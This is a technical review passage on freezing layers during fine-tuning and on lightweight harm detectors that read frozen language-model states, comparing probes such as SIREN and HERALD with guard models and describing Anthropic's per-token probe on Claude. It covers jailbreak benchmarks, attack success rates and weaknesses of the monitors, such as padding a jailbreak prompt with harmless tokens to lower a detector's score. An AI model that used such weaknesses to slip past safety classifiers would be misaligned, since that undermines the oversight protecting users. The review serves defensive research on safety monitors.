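The matrix B turns an input x into features and stands for the pretrained layers. The vector v turns the features into a prediction and stands for the output layer. For a training example with the correct answer y, the error is e = v·Bx − y. A gradient step of size η on the squared error makes two changes:

v ← v − 2η·e·Bx

B ← B − 2η·e·v xᵀ

Here v xᵀ is the matrix of products of each entry of v with each entry of x. If an input u is at right angles to all the training inputs, then x·u = 0, and the second step changes the features Bu by −2η·e·v(x·u) = 0. The features of u therefore keep their pretrained values throughout training, but v changes, so the prediction for u combines pretrained features with an output layer fitted to the changed features of the training inputs.

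For example, suppose the inputs are two-dimensional, the correct answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has produced the ideal single feature, B = (1, 1). Then v = 2 would give the correct answer for every input. The only training example is x = (1, 0) with y = 2, and v starts at 0.

With η = 0.1, the first step raises v to 0.4 and leaves B unchanged, because the change to B is proportional to v, which starts at 0. The second step raises v to 0.72 and the first entry of B to 1.128. The second entry of B stays at 1 because the training input has a zero there. If the steps are very small, v² and the square of B's first entry grow by equal amounts, so v² minus that square stays at −1. Training stops when v times B's first entry equals 2, at v = 1.25 and B = (1.60, 1).

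| Method | v | B | Prediction for (1, 0), correct answer 2 | Prediction for (0, 1), correct answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.25 | (1.60, 1) | 2 | 1.25 |
| Probe first, then full fine-tuning | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Full fine-tuning and the probe both fit the example perfectly. Full fine-tuning did so partly by scaling up the feature along the training direction, so v stopped short of the value that the other direction needs. The probe could change only v, so it had to fit the example through v alone. If full fine-tuning starts from the probe's solution, there is no error to correct, so the weights don't change.

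Stopping early wouldn't help in this example, because the prediction for (0, 1) equals v, and v only rises towards 1.25. Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for their model and checked it on the real networks. Even when they used the shifted images to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% on those images, compared with 67.1% for probing.

The example also shows why the pretrained features have to be good. If pretraining had produced B = (1, 1.5), the probe would predict 3 for the input (0, 1), while full fine-tuning would predict about 1.9, much closer to the correct value of 2, because the error from training mostly cancels the error from pretraining. When no choice of v fits all the training examples, full fine-tuning can adjust B until one does, which explains its advantage on familiar data.

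Real networks fit the theory less closely. On the animal images, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved more, as predicted, but in the theoretical model those of unfamiliar images would not move at all. Photographs of polar bears and black bears have much in common, so they are far from orthogonal. Fitting the probe first cut both movements to about a twentieth, which supports that part of the theory more strongly.

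Kumar and colleagues also found that the ranking reverses under conditions consistent with their theory. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning reached 71% on the shifted animal images and probing reached 66%. Other work shows that the reversal isn't rare. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven training methods on images from unfamiliar domains and gives linear probing the lowest average accuracy, 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, 73%. The six methods other than probing performed similarly. Freezing everything below the output layer can therefore give worse results than full fine-tuning when the pretrained features aren't good enough.

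Later evidence supports training a probe before fine-tuning more strongly than it supports the claim that probes beat full training. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports that this two-stage method outperformed standard fine-tuning on transformer language models, both on text similar to the training data and on text that differed from it. The method also changed the features less, and its probing stage produced much larger output weights. In the two-layer model, larger output weights (v) mean that a smaller change in the features can correct the same error.

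### When early, middle or late layers are the ones to train

Kumar and colleagues trained only on familiar data. A developer who already has some examples of a new attack must instead adapt a detector to that attack without losing what it could do before. Lee and colleagues studied this second case using images, and found that retraining early layers worked better for corrupted pictures and retraining late layers worked better for changed labels. In a typical run, they trained a network on 50,000 ordinary images and then retrained one part of it on 1,000 corrupted ones.

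The two-layer model can show why the best part to retrain depends on what has changed. In this example, the model starts from the ideal solution, v = 2 and B = (1, 1). A change in the inputs then means that (0, 1) should give 4, while (1, 0) should still give 2. The only new training example is (0, 1).

| Part retrained | v | B | Prediction for (0, 1), correct answer 4 | Prediction for (1, 0), correct answer 2 |
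|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 2 | (1, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| Both layers | 2.40 | (1, 1.66) | 4 | 2.40 |
| Last layer only | 4 | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 |

Here the output layer should stay frozen. Retraining B alone changes the one feature weight that is out of date, whereas any change to v also affects answers that were already right. Lee and colleagues prove a similar result for two-layer networks when the new data contain only a few new directions. If the answers to all inputs had doubled instead, changing v alone would have been the right repair. This is also true in one of Lee and colleagues' image tests, which replaces every label y with 9 − y. The network's features are as useful as before, and only the step from features to labels has to change.

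On corrupted versions of small images, retraining only the first block of layers beat full fine-tuning by an average of almost 3 points. On the satellite images, retraining the last three layers gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for the whole network and 36.0% for the embedding layer. Lee and colleagues also tested two rules that use gradients to choose layers automatically. One rule, which favors layers with large gradients relative to their weights, worked well and could beat full fine-tuning, but it did not beat the best choice made by hand.

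Training the whole network did the most damage when there were no labels. In one experiment, a network adapted to a stream of corrupted images by making its own predictions more confident and consistent, and it kept each update. Updating only the first block raised accuracy from 46.5% to 49.0%, but updating the whole network reduced it to 1.8%. With no correct answers to constrain the updates, freezing most of the network prevented this collapse.

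### How many layers a text classifier needs

Researchers were freezing the lower layers of text models to save memory long before these image results. Lee, Tang and Lin (2019), in *What Would Elsa Do?*, measured how much this hurts performance. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two early transformer models with 12 or 24 layers. Starting from the input, they froze the embeddings and between half and all of the layers, then trained the rest on standard language tasks. The table shows the results for the 12-layer BERT.

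| Layers frozen | Sentiment of a sentence | Whether one sentence implies another | Whether a sentence is grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 84.2 | 58.3 |
| First 9 | 90.8 | 82.0 | 47.5 |
| All 12 | 84.9 | 56.4 | 29.4 |

The first two columns are accuracies, and the last is a correlation, where guessing scores 0. Training about a quarter of the layers was usually enough to reach 90% of the full model's score, while training only the output layer reached 64% on average. Lee, Tang and Lin left the grammar task out of the 90% figure as an outlier. Its lower score is still a warning, because judging grammar seems to require details that the frozen layers do not supply in a usable form. Judging sentiment needs much less detail, and the 24-layer models even improved slightly on that task when 12 to 16 layers were frozen.

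These scores probably understate what partial training can do. In every run, Lee, Tang and Lin used the learning rate that worked best for full training, and Cunningham and colleagues later found that the best rate depends strongly on how many layers are trained. The tests also used familiar text, so they don't measure robustness.

Both this work and the image studies used models that are small by current standards. The largest of these text models had 355 million parameters. Kumar and colleagues expected the advantage of frozen features to grow as pretraining improved. If they are right, their theory is more relevant to current models, but that expectation needs to be tested separately.

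### What freezing keeps in larger language models

Recent studies of freezing parts of a language model mostly concern forgetting, the loss of old abilities during further training. A detector built on a separate branch can lose some abilities, such as writing poetry, without harm. Losing what it learned in pretraining about unfamiliar languages, ciphers or subjects matters more, because an attacker may use them.

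Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) show in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that a model can fail at an old task while still holding the knowledge it needs. They trained a small model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. After the new training finished, they gave the model a brief refresher on half of the old questions, and it answered 96% of the other half correctly.

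Zheng and colleagues traced the early damage largely to the bottom layers, including the embeddings. Freezing those layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, with no loss on the new ones. Mixing in 20% of the old training data instead raised it to 77%. Freezing is therefore a partial substitute when the old data is no longer available.

They also tried freezing on existing models and tasks, and the results depended on how much the model had to learn. The scores below are averages over all tasks, measured after the last one.

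| Further training | No layers frozen | Best freezing setting | Bottom six layers frozen throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight instruction tasks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 47.4 | 53.2 (three layers) | 51.9 |
| Ten rounds of edited facts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62.5 | 70.9 (one layer, after the first round) | 51.5 |
| Ten rounds of new concepts, Pythia-410M | 36.0 | 42.2 (two layers, after the first round) | 30.3 |

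Freezing six layers still helped when the tasks resembled what the model had already learned, but it gave worse results than freezing none when the model had to learn new facts.

Other experiments protected old abilities by freezing the opposite end of the network. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) trained the 28-layer language model Qwen2-7B, part of a larger model that also handles images, on five tasks in a row. Training the first 23 layers and freezing the last five taught the new tasks about as well as training every layer, with much less forgetting. Training only the last five layers also caused little forgetting, but the model learned little.

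In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) favour training the middle layers. They placed low-rank adapters in different fifths of the network while keeping the number of trained parameters nearly constant. On school mathematics problems, adapters in the upper middle of OLMo2-7B gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% for adapters in every layer. Adapters in only the first or last fifth usually did worse than adapters in every layer. The evidence that training only the middle layers also reduces forgetting is weak. On one measure of how well the 13-billion-parameter model still predicted text, middle adapters scored 14.54, compared with 14.70 for adapters in every layer (lower is better).

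A third study got its worst result from freezing the lower half, but it is weak evidence about any layer. In *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Qwen3-0.6B on Chinese text. On a Chinese knowledge test, the model scored 29.4% with its upper half frozen, 26.6% with nothing frozen and 25.4% with its lower half frozen. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%, and the models with the two lower scores had learned almost nothing that the test measures.

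Freezing may work by limiting how much a model can change, wherever the frozen weights are, which would reconcile these results. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) supports this for factual knowledge. The researchers froze many subsets of weights and found that forgetting rose with the amount of new factual material the model learned, whichever subset they froze. Training the full model lowered its accuracy on previously known facts by 15 percentage points. Self-distillation, which trains a model to stay close to its own earlier outputs, limited forgetting as well as freezing did, without reducing learning. If this holds for detectors, a penalty on changing the model's outputs could replace freezing, though it would not save any compute at deployment.

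*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (2025) also found that freezing weights can limit new learning. The study adapted models to new languages while freezing selected columns of weights rather than whole layers. In tests with Igbo, freezing a larger share preserved more of the model's chat ability and safety in the original language, but worsened translation from Igbo into English, particularly when more than 37.5% of the weights were frozen.

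### Testing the theory on harmful requests

In the experiment by Cunningham and colleagues, full training did best on held-out attacks, though only slightly better than retraining the last layers. If the image results carried over directly to harm detection, a probe on frozen layers should have beaten full training on these attacks. The experiment shows that freezing most of a model reduces accuracy only slightly, but it gives no evidence that freezing makes a detector more robust.

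There are two reasons to expect less distortion here than in the image experiments. First, in the theory, much of the damage comes from an output layer that starts from random or zero weights. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers to complete a sentence with "harmful" or "not". The language model already had output weights for these words, so full training started from something closer to the probe-first remedy. Second, the shift between training and test prompts may have been fairly small. The harmful prompts in both sets all concerned biological weapons, and the training set included ciphers, translations and jailbreak templates, so there would be fewer directions that training left unchanged.

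*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) used a wider range of text and did find a large loss outside the training data. It compared 400-million-parameter classifiers, trained to recognise unsafe prompts by updating either all their weights or only low-rank adapters, with an 8-billion-parameter model that was only given instructions. Every trained classifier beat the larger model on familiar prompts but did worse on jailbreaks, and the classifiers wrongly flagged many more harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. These gaps were wider than the gap between the two training methods, so restricting training to adapters did not come close to solving the problem. However, the instructed model was 20 times larger, so its size may explain its advantage better than its unchanged features do.

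A proper test would train every detector from the same model on the same labelled prompts. It would compare a linear probe, a model with a few layers retrained, one with half its layers retrained, and two fully retrained models, one starting from a new output layer and the other from the fitted probe. Each would need its own learning rate, chosen using only prompts similar to the training data, and enough repeated runs to detect small differences. The test prompts should differ from the training data in increasing steps, for example a new wording, a new language, a new kind of attack and finally a new kind of harm. Harmless prompts must change in the same way at each step, or a detector could score well by flagging anything unfamiliar.

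If feature distortion occurs, full training from a new output layer should perform better than the frozen versions on familiar prompts but worse as the prompts become more distant. Starting from the probe should remove most of that loss. The researchers could also measure how far training moved the internal states of familiar and unfamiliar prompts. If full training still performed better at every distance, its extra compute would be the only reason left to prefer frozen layers.

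## Readers of frozen layers against dedicated guard models

Cunningham and colleagues found that classifiers built on Claude's frozen layers came close to a fully trained one. Outsiders cannot repeat that experiment because Anthropic does not release the model's weights, but several groups have run looser versions on open models. They train a small classifier on a frozen model's states and compare it with guard models such as Llama Guard 3. The small classifiers usually match or beat the guard models. But they have often been trained on the benchmark's own training data, while most of the guard models have not, which probably explains much of the lead.

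### SIREN: selected entries from every layer

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, built SIREN, which reads every layer of a frozen model, as Anthropic's later probe on Claude also does. They average each layer's states over all the tokens of a text and fit a linear probe to that average. Training penalises the sum of the absolute sizes of the probe's weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful entries towards zero. The size of each remaining weight then indicates how much its entry helps, and each entry gets a share

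s_j = |w_j| / (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_D|)

D is the number of entries in the layer's state. Jiao and colleagues keep the smallest set of entries whose shares add up to more than a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.9. If a layer had four entries with shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, a threshold of 0.6 would keep the first two. On Llama-3.2-1B, the 0.6 threshold kept 571 of 32,706 entries across all layers. SIREN's average F1 was 84.0 with those entries and 85.7 with all of them.

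Each layer also gets a weight based on the F1 score, f, of its own probe on validation data:

a = (f − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

The best layer gets a weight of 1 and the worst gets 0, which removes it. If the probes' scores ranged from 70 to 80, a layer scoring 78 would get 0.8. SIREN multiplies the selected entries by these weights, joins them into one vector and passes it to a neural network with two or three hidden layers. That network can rescale its inputs, so the layer weights mostly give it a useful starting point. The layer weights raised average F1 by 1.3 points over equal weights on the two models tested, and close to half of that gain came from one benchmark, OpenAI Moderation.

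On Qwen3-4B, SIREN trains about 14 million parameters, while Qwen3Guard-4B, a guard model built from the same base, has about 4 billion trained parameters. The paper's figure of a 250-fold reduction comes from this comparison. The reduction applies only to training, because SIREN still needs the whole base model to produce the states it reads.

Jiao and colleagues also estimate that a guard model takes about four times as much compute to run as SIREN. Their formula includes the four tokens of the guard model's verdict but omits reading the prompt, which both detectors must do. For a 128-token prompt, the guard model processes about 131 tokens and SIREN 128, a difference of 2%. SIREN saves much more if it reads the states of the model that is already answering the user.

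### Where SIREN's lead comes from

The table shows macro F1 scores averaged over seven benchmarks. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for harmful texts and the F1 for harmless ones.

| Underlying model | SIREN | Guard model built from it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

Using the same base model for both detectors rules out size and pretraining as explanations. The training data still differ, because SIREN learned from the training portions of all seven benchmarks. Benchmarks disagree about what counts as harmful, and SIREN's training data included examples labeled by each one's rules.

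This can matter a lot on OpenAI Moderation, where SIREN scored 91.2 on Qwen3-4B and the guard model scored 78.3. That gap accounts for more than half of SIREN's lead in the average. SIREN's training data include 1,344 of the collection's 1,680 examples, leaving at most 336 for the test. On ToxicChat and WildGuardMix, Qwen3Guard beat SIREN at both model sizes.

Jiao and colleagues also trained SIREN on the internal states of Llama Guard 3 8B. It scored 87.1, ten points above the guard model's own verdicts and slightly above SIREN on the ordinary Llama model. The result for Qwen3Guard-4B was similar, at 87.6. Full safety training had evidently made the states a little more useful. The guard models lose most of their points when turning these states into a verdict, the step where training on the benchmark's labels would help most.

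Jiao and colleagues credit much of SIREN's performance to combining layers. Linear probes on single layers of Qwen3-4B peaked at about 79 in the middle of the network, roughly 8 points below SIREN. But some of that gap may come from SIREN's final classifier, which is non-linear and so could learn to recognise which collection a text resembles and apply that collection's standard.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* gives another reason to doubt that combining layers is worth 8 points. Its probe, a neural network that reads only the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 83.5 on AEGIS 2.0 and 82.7 on BeaverTails. SIREN, using the same model, scored 82.9 and 83.8. The comparison is rough because the last-layer probe learned one collection at a time, which is easier.

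The best evidence for SIREN comes from Think, the one benchmark it had not trained on. Think contains reasoning that three models wrote in response to harmful prompts, labeled by human annotators. SIREN beat the guard models on text from all three, by an average of 11.2 points at the 8-billion-parameter size. Reasoning text may be as unfamiliar to Llama Guard as to SIREN, because Meta trained Llama Guard on prompts and replies.

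SIREN also flagged more of Think's unsafe passages token by token than a version of Qwen3Guard trained for token-by-token detection. The test counted only unsafe passages caught at a fixed threshold, so a detector that flagged all passages more readily would also have scored well.

### HERALD: the shape of a curve across layers

SIREN's final network receives entries from all layers at once. HERALD, the detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, instead follows one quantity from layer to layer. At each layer it measures how closely the last token's state, h, points along that layer's harm direction, v:

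p = (h·v) / (|h| |v|)

This is a cosine, so the growth of the states with depth cannot raise it. The direction comes from linear discriminant analysis:

v ∝ S⁻¹ (average harmful state − average harmless state)

The matrix S measures how much the states vary among prompts with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which such prompts differ widely, perhaps because of length or style. This raised average F1 by 0.5 to 0.8 points over a plain difference of averages.

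HERALD then uses seven features to describe the curve of p across the layers. The table shows these features for two invented curves in a five-layer model, with an onset threshold of 0.15. The steady curve is 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, and the uneven one is 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.4.

| Feature | Steady curve | Uneven curve |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the last layer | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average over all layers | 0.2 | 0.12 |
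| Total rise, last layer minus first | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Curvature, the average absolute change in slope | 0 | 0.2 |
| Monotonicity, the share of steps that go up | 1 | 0.75 |
| Onset, the first layer above the threshold | 3 | 5 |
| Value at the onset layer | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A probe on the last layer alone could not distinguish these curves. HERALD passes the seven features to a network with 288 parameters. That count excludes the harm directions, which add about 131,000 fitted numbers for a 32-layer model with 4,096-entry vectors. The total is still far smaller than a guard model's parameter count.

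HERALD was trained only on WildGuardMix, so most of its benchmarks test transfer to datasets it was not trained on. The main results label the guard models A to D, and an appendix gives their names. The strongest is Llama Guard 3 8B. The last row averages the scores above it.

| Benchmark | HERALD on Llama-3.1-8B | HERALD on OLMo2-7B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 84.1 | 88.7 | 88.4 |
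| HarmBench | 97.6 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 69.5 | 73.1 | 81.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 98.4 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| ToxicChat | 64.9 | 74.6 | 78.9 |
| WildGuardMix | 86.3 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| WildJailbreak | 95.8 | 98.4 | 96.4 |
| XSTest | 93.7 | 95.8 | 93.9 |
| Average | 86.3 | 89.4 | 90.3 |

Llama Guard 3's eight benchmark scores average 90.3, not the 87.8 printed in the paper, which puts it ahead of the OLMo2 version of HERALD instead of behind it. The OLMo2 version still scores higher on five of the eight benchmarks. The Llama-3.1-8B version of HERALD, which has the same base model as Llama Guard 3, beats it only on SimpleSafetyTests, by 0.1 points.

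The paper's strongest claim concerns jailbreaks, but only the OLMo2 version beats every guard model on WildJailbreak. That benchmark also shares a source with HERALD's training data. On the 412 WildJailbreak prompts least like the training set, the lead over Llama Guard 3 shrank from 2.0 points to 0.9.

The guard model beats the OLMo2 version by the most on OpenAI Moderation (8.4 points) and ToxicChat (4.3 points). *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* suggests that these benchmarks contain many implicit harms, which do not produce a steadily rising curve. On Llama, for instance, the curve for jailbreaks passed the onset threshold at about layer 7, while the curve for social stereotypes did not pass it until about layer 19.

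Different labelling standards probably matter as well. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) also trained detectors on WildGuardMix and tested them on ToxicChat. Their linear probe caught 79% of the toxic prompts and flagged 12.5% of the harmless ones. Because only about 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic, two thirds of the flags were false alarms. Their more flexible detectors flagged requests for a love story in which the girl dies and for bikini wallpapers, both labelled harmless in ToxicChat.

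### HERALD against a good single-layer probe

HERALD's main results include two other methods that read internal states, a linear classifier on embeddings and a method that uses the change in state between fixed layers. Both are weak. The supplementary tests include a much stronger baseline, which reads the best single layer for each model, chosen on validation data. It scored 0.8 points lower than HERALD on Llama and OLMo2 and 1.3 lower on Mistral. One appendix table reports a gap of 1.8 on OLMo2, but it compares an average over seven benchmarks with one over eight. Over the same seven benchmarks, the gap is 1.0.

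When the small network received the cosines from all layers instead of the seven features, it scored 85.2 on Llama, compared with 85.5 for the best single layer. Access to more layers therefore did not produce the small gain by itself. The hand-made description of the curve seems to help slightly, perhaps because it leaves the classifier less to learn.

It is unclear what the curve tracks. HERALD reads the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that states tend to group by whether the model is about to refuse. Removing the harm direction at the layer where the curve rose fastest cut Llama's refusals on 200 jailbreak prompts from 94.5% to 61%. The same removal at layer 4 or layer 30 left refusals at 88–89%. The direction influences refusal, so HERALD may partly be predicting refusal. Latent Guard reduces this risk by reading the request's last token.

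Attackers can also exploit the choice of token. Adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts lowered HERALD's F1 on WildGuardMix from 86.3 to 81.5.

### Middle layers, learned tokens and extra terms

An earlier method, Layer Enhanced Classification, used one layer at a time. In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) fitted a linear classifier at each layer of several small models and found that middle layers usually did best. With plenty of training data, their advantage over the last layer was small. On both Llama Guard 3 models, the best middle layer scored 96 and the last layer 94. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, both layers scored 95.

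The unmodified guard models scored only 65 and 71 on the same test, but the new classifiers had an advantage. All the unsafe prompts came from SALAD-Bench and all the safe ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations. A classifier trained on these prompts could therefore succeed by recognising their source, which the guard models had no chance to learn to do. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of shortcut in other probes.

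Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, let training decide which tokens and layers to use. Their detector first reduces each layer to one vector by combining its tokens, then combines the layer vectors in the same way. In the cheaper of two learned versions, a gate gives every token a score and a share of the total weight:

s_i = tanh(w·h_i)

a_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_T))

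The layer's vector is the sum of the token states h_i, weighted by a_i. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, one token can weigh at most about 7.4 times as much as another. In a 100-token prompt, no token can get more than 7% of the total weight, so the gate cannot put most of the weight on a single revealing word. The version that needs more compute uses small attention modules, which do not have this limit and can relate tokens to one another.

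The more flexible methods scored higher. On WildGuardMix with Llama-3.2-3B, simple pooling scored 82.8, the gate 86.0 and the attention version 88.6. The three methods ranked in the same order on ToxicChat with all three language models tested. For toxic prompts, the gate gave above-average weight to layers 17 to 28 of the 28-layer model, so it drew on the later part of the network rather than a single layer.

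Attention is slower than the gate, though. Reading a prompt and producing one token took 26 milliseconds without a detector, 31 with the gate and 40 with attention. Running Llama Guard 3 first raised the total to 123. The gap between the detectors would matter less for longer replies, since each detector reads the prompt only once.

Oldfield and colleagues stayed with a single layer and made the classifier more flexible. Their truncated polynomial classifier takes the average state z and computes

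P(z) = b + w·z + Q₂(z) + Q₃(z) + Q₄(z) + Q₅(z)

Q_k(z) = λ_1 (u_1·z)^k + … + λ_64 (u_64·z)^k

Each Q has its own λ and u. The first two terms of P are an ordinary linear probe. Q₂ can respond to pairs of entries that are large together, Q₃ to groups of three, and so on. The team trained one term at a time and froze the earlier ones, so the classifier also works if the calculation stops early. With a confidence setting of 0.1, a prompt with a probability of 0.97 after the linear part would be classified immediately, while one at 0.6 would go on to Q₂.

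Stopping early often matched the full polynomial's performance while using, on average, only slightly more parameters than the linear probe. The saving is negligible because the full polynomial for Gemma-3-27B has just 1.4 million parameters, about 0.005% as many as the language model. Cunningham and colleagues' cascade saved far more because its second stage was a whole language model.

The polynomial also raised F1 on WildGuardMix only modestly, from 88.0 to 88.9 on Gemma and by 0.04 to 1.35 points across four models. The choice of layer mattered about as much. On Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes at layers 10 to 24 scored between 83.2 and 85.2.

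### Which comparisons are fair

Most of these methods have a WildGuardMix score, and every reader of frozen layers that has one was trained on WildGuardMix. "All" in the second column means the detector reads every layer.

| Method and underlying model | Layers read | Trained parameters | Benchmark | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 4,097 | WildGuardMix | 84.8 |
| Truncated polynomial, Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 1.05 million | WildGuardMix | 85.2 |
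| HERALD, Llama-3.1-8B | All | 0.13 million | WildGuardMix | 86.3 |
| SIREN, Qwen3-4B | All | 14 million | WildGuardMix | 88.3 |
| Learned gate, Llama-3.2-3B | All | 0.1 million | WildGuardMix | 86.0 |
| Attention version, Llama-3.2-3B | All | 35 million | WildGuardMix | 88.6 |
| WildGuard, Mistral-7B | Fully trained | 7 billion | WildGuardMix | 88.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, Qwen3-4B | Fully trained | 4 billion | WildGuardMix | 90.6 |
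| Last-layer network, Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 12.6 million | AEGIS 2.0 | 83.5 |
| Layer Enhanced Classification, Llama Guard 3 8B | 12 | 4,097 | SALAD-Bench and LMSYS-Chat-1M | 96 |

Small differences in this table mean little, partly because the papers do not all use the same version of F1. Their tests of guard models vary even more. On WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 8B scored 76.9 in Oldfield and colleagues' test, 81.3 in Jiao and colleagues' and 86.8 in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*. This ten-point spread is larger than most of the leads the papers report, so a reader of frozen layers can look much better or worse than a guard model depending on how the researchers ran the guard model.

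Comparing the readers with one another is safer. On Llama-3.1-8B, they all scored within two points on WildGuardMix: 84.8 for a linear probe on one layer, 85.2 for the polynomial, 86.3 for HERALD and 86.7 for SIREN. The difference was larger on Llama-3.2-3B, where a linear probe on layer 12 scored 84.6 and the attention version scored 88.6. The attention version can combine information across tokens, as can the retrained layer that clearly beat probes in Cunningham and colleagues' experiment.

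A fair comparison with a guard model would use the same underlying model, the same training data and a test set that neither detector has seen. SIREN's main comparison meets only the first of these conditions. Its test on Think also uses an unseen test set, but the training data still differ.

Meyoyan and Del Corro compare models with more similar training data. Their attention version learned from WildGuardMix, the collection that WildGuard's developers created to train and test their guard model. WildGuard led by 88.9 to 88.6 on WildGuardMix. On ToxicChat, which the attention version had not trained on, the attention version led by 72.9 to 70.8, although its underlying model has less than half as many parameters. Feature distortion would predict this pattern.

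The differences in scores are too small to show which approach is better. WildGuard also had to learn to judge replies and refusals, it started from a different base model, and its scores come from an earlier paper. Meyoyan and Del Corro treat such comparisons as indicative. A better comparison would fully fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B on the WildGuardMix prompts and test it on ToxicChat alongside the attention version. This would remove all three confounds, and the model is small enough to train several times.

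## Probes in deployed models: every layer of Claude, one layer of Gemini

In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each described a probe designed for a model that the public uses. Anthropic's probe reads every layer of Claude, and Google DeepMind's reads a single layer about halfway up Gemini. The probes also differ in how they combine tokens, in their training data and in the kind of harm they detect. We can therefore learn little about the choice of layers by comparing their results, except where a team varied only the layers.

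### One score from all of Claude's layers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a probe that looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier probes classified prompts. This one scores the whole exchange, meaning the prompt and the reply so far, and it produces a new score at every token, so the system can stop a reply partway through. The score for token t is

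z_t = w_1·h_t(1) + w_2·h_t(2) + … + w_L·h_t(L) + b

Here h_t(k) is the token's state after layer k, w_k is a separate set of weights for that layer and L is the number of layers. Joining all the states into one long vector and fitting a linear probe to it gives the same formula. In the paper's example, a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

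A probe that reads every layer can use information that is missing from the last layer. Each layer's state is a running total of what the layers so far have added, so a probe that gives layer 20 the weights w and layer 19 the weights −w scores only what layer 20 added. If layer 30 later removes that contribution, a probe on layer 30 alone could not recover it.

### Training on labels for whole exchanges

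The labels in the training data apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token as it arrives. Anthropic's team changed the training in two ways to deal with this. The first change averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Without averaging, one token with an unusually high score could flag a harmless exchange. If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 20, the average is −0.6, which is still on the harmless side of zero. A run of harmful tokens raises the average much further. Windows of about 16 tokens let fewer attacks through than shorter or longer ones. Once the probe is in use, the team replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which stores one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

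The second change concerns the loss. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless text and then diverge, one into harmful content and the other not. If every token counts equally, the shared opening appears once with the label "harmful" and once with "harmless", and training pushes its score towards a probability of one half. The team therefore weights each position by its own score:

loss = Σ a_t · CE(y, sigmoid(z̄_t))

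a_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. CE is the cross-entropy, which grows as the probe gives less probability to the correct label. The constant τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The table shows the effect on an invented exchange whose four positions score −4, −4, −4 and 3.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
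|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.78 | 3.04 |

In the harmful exchange, these scores are low at first and high once the harm appears, as the developers want. Equal weights penalise the probe heavily for the low early scores, while softmax weights hardly penalise it. In the harmless exchange, the last score is a false alarm that would cut off the reply, and softmax weights penalise it about four times as heavily as equal weights do.

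The attack success rate was highest with neither change, lower with either one alone, and lowest with both. The combination also beat training on the highest score reached so far, a method that corrects only one position at a time and can be hard to optimise.

### How much the extra layers help

Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people who had not contributed to the training data tried to get weapons information out of Claude. It set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With a probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate was about 1.4%. Probes on fewer layers consistently did worse.

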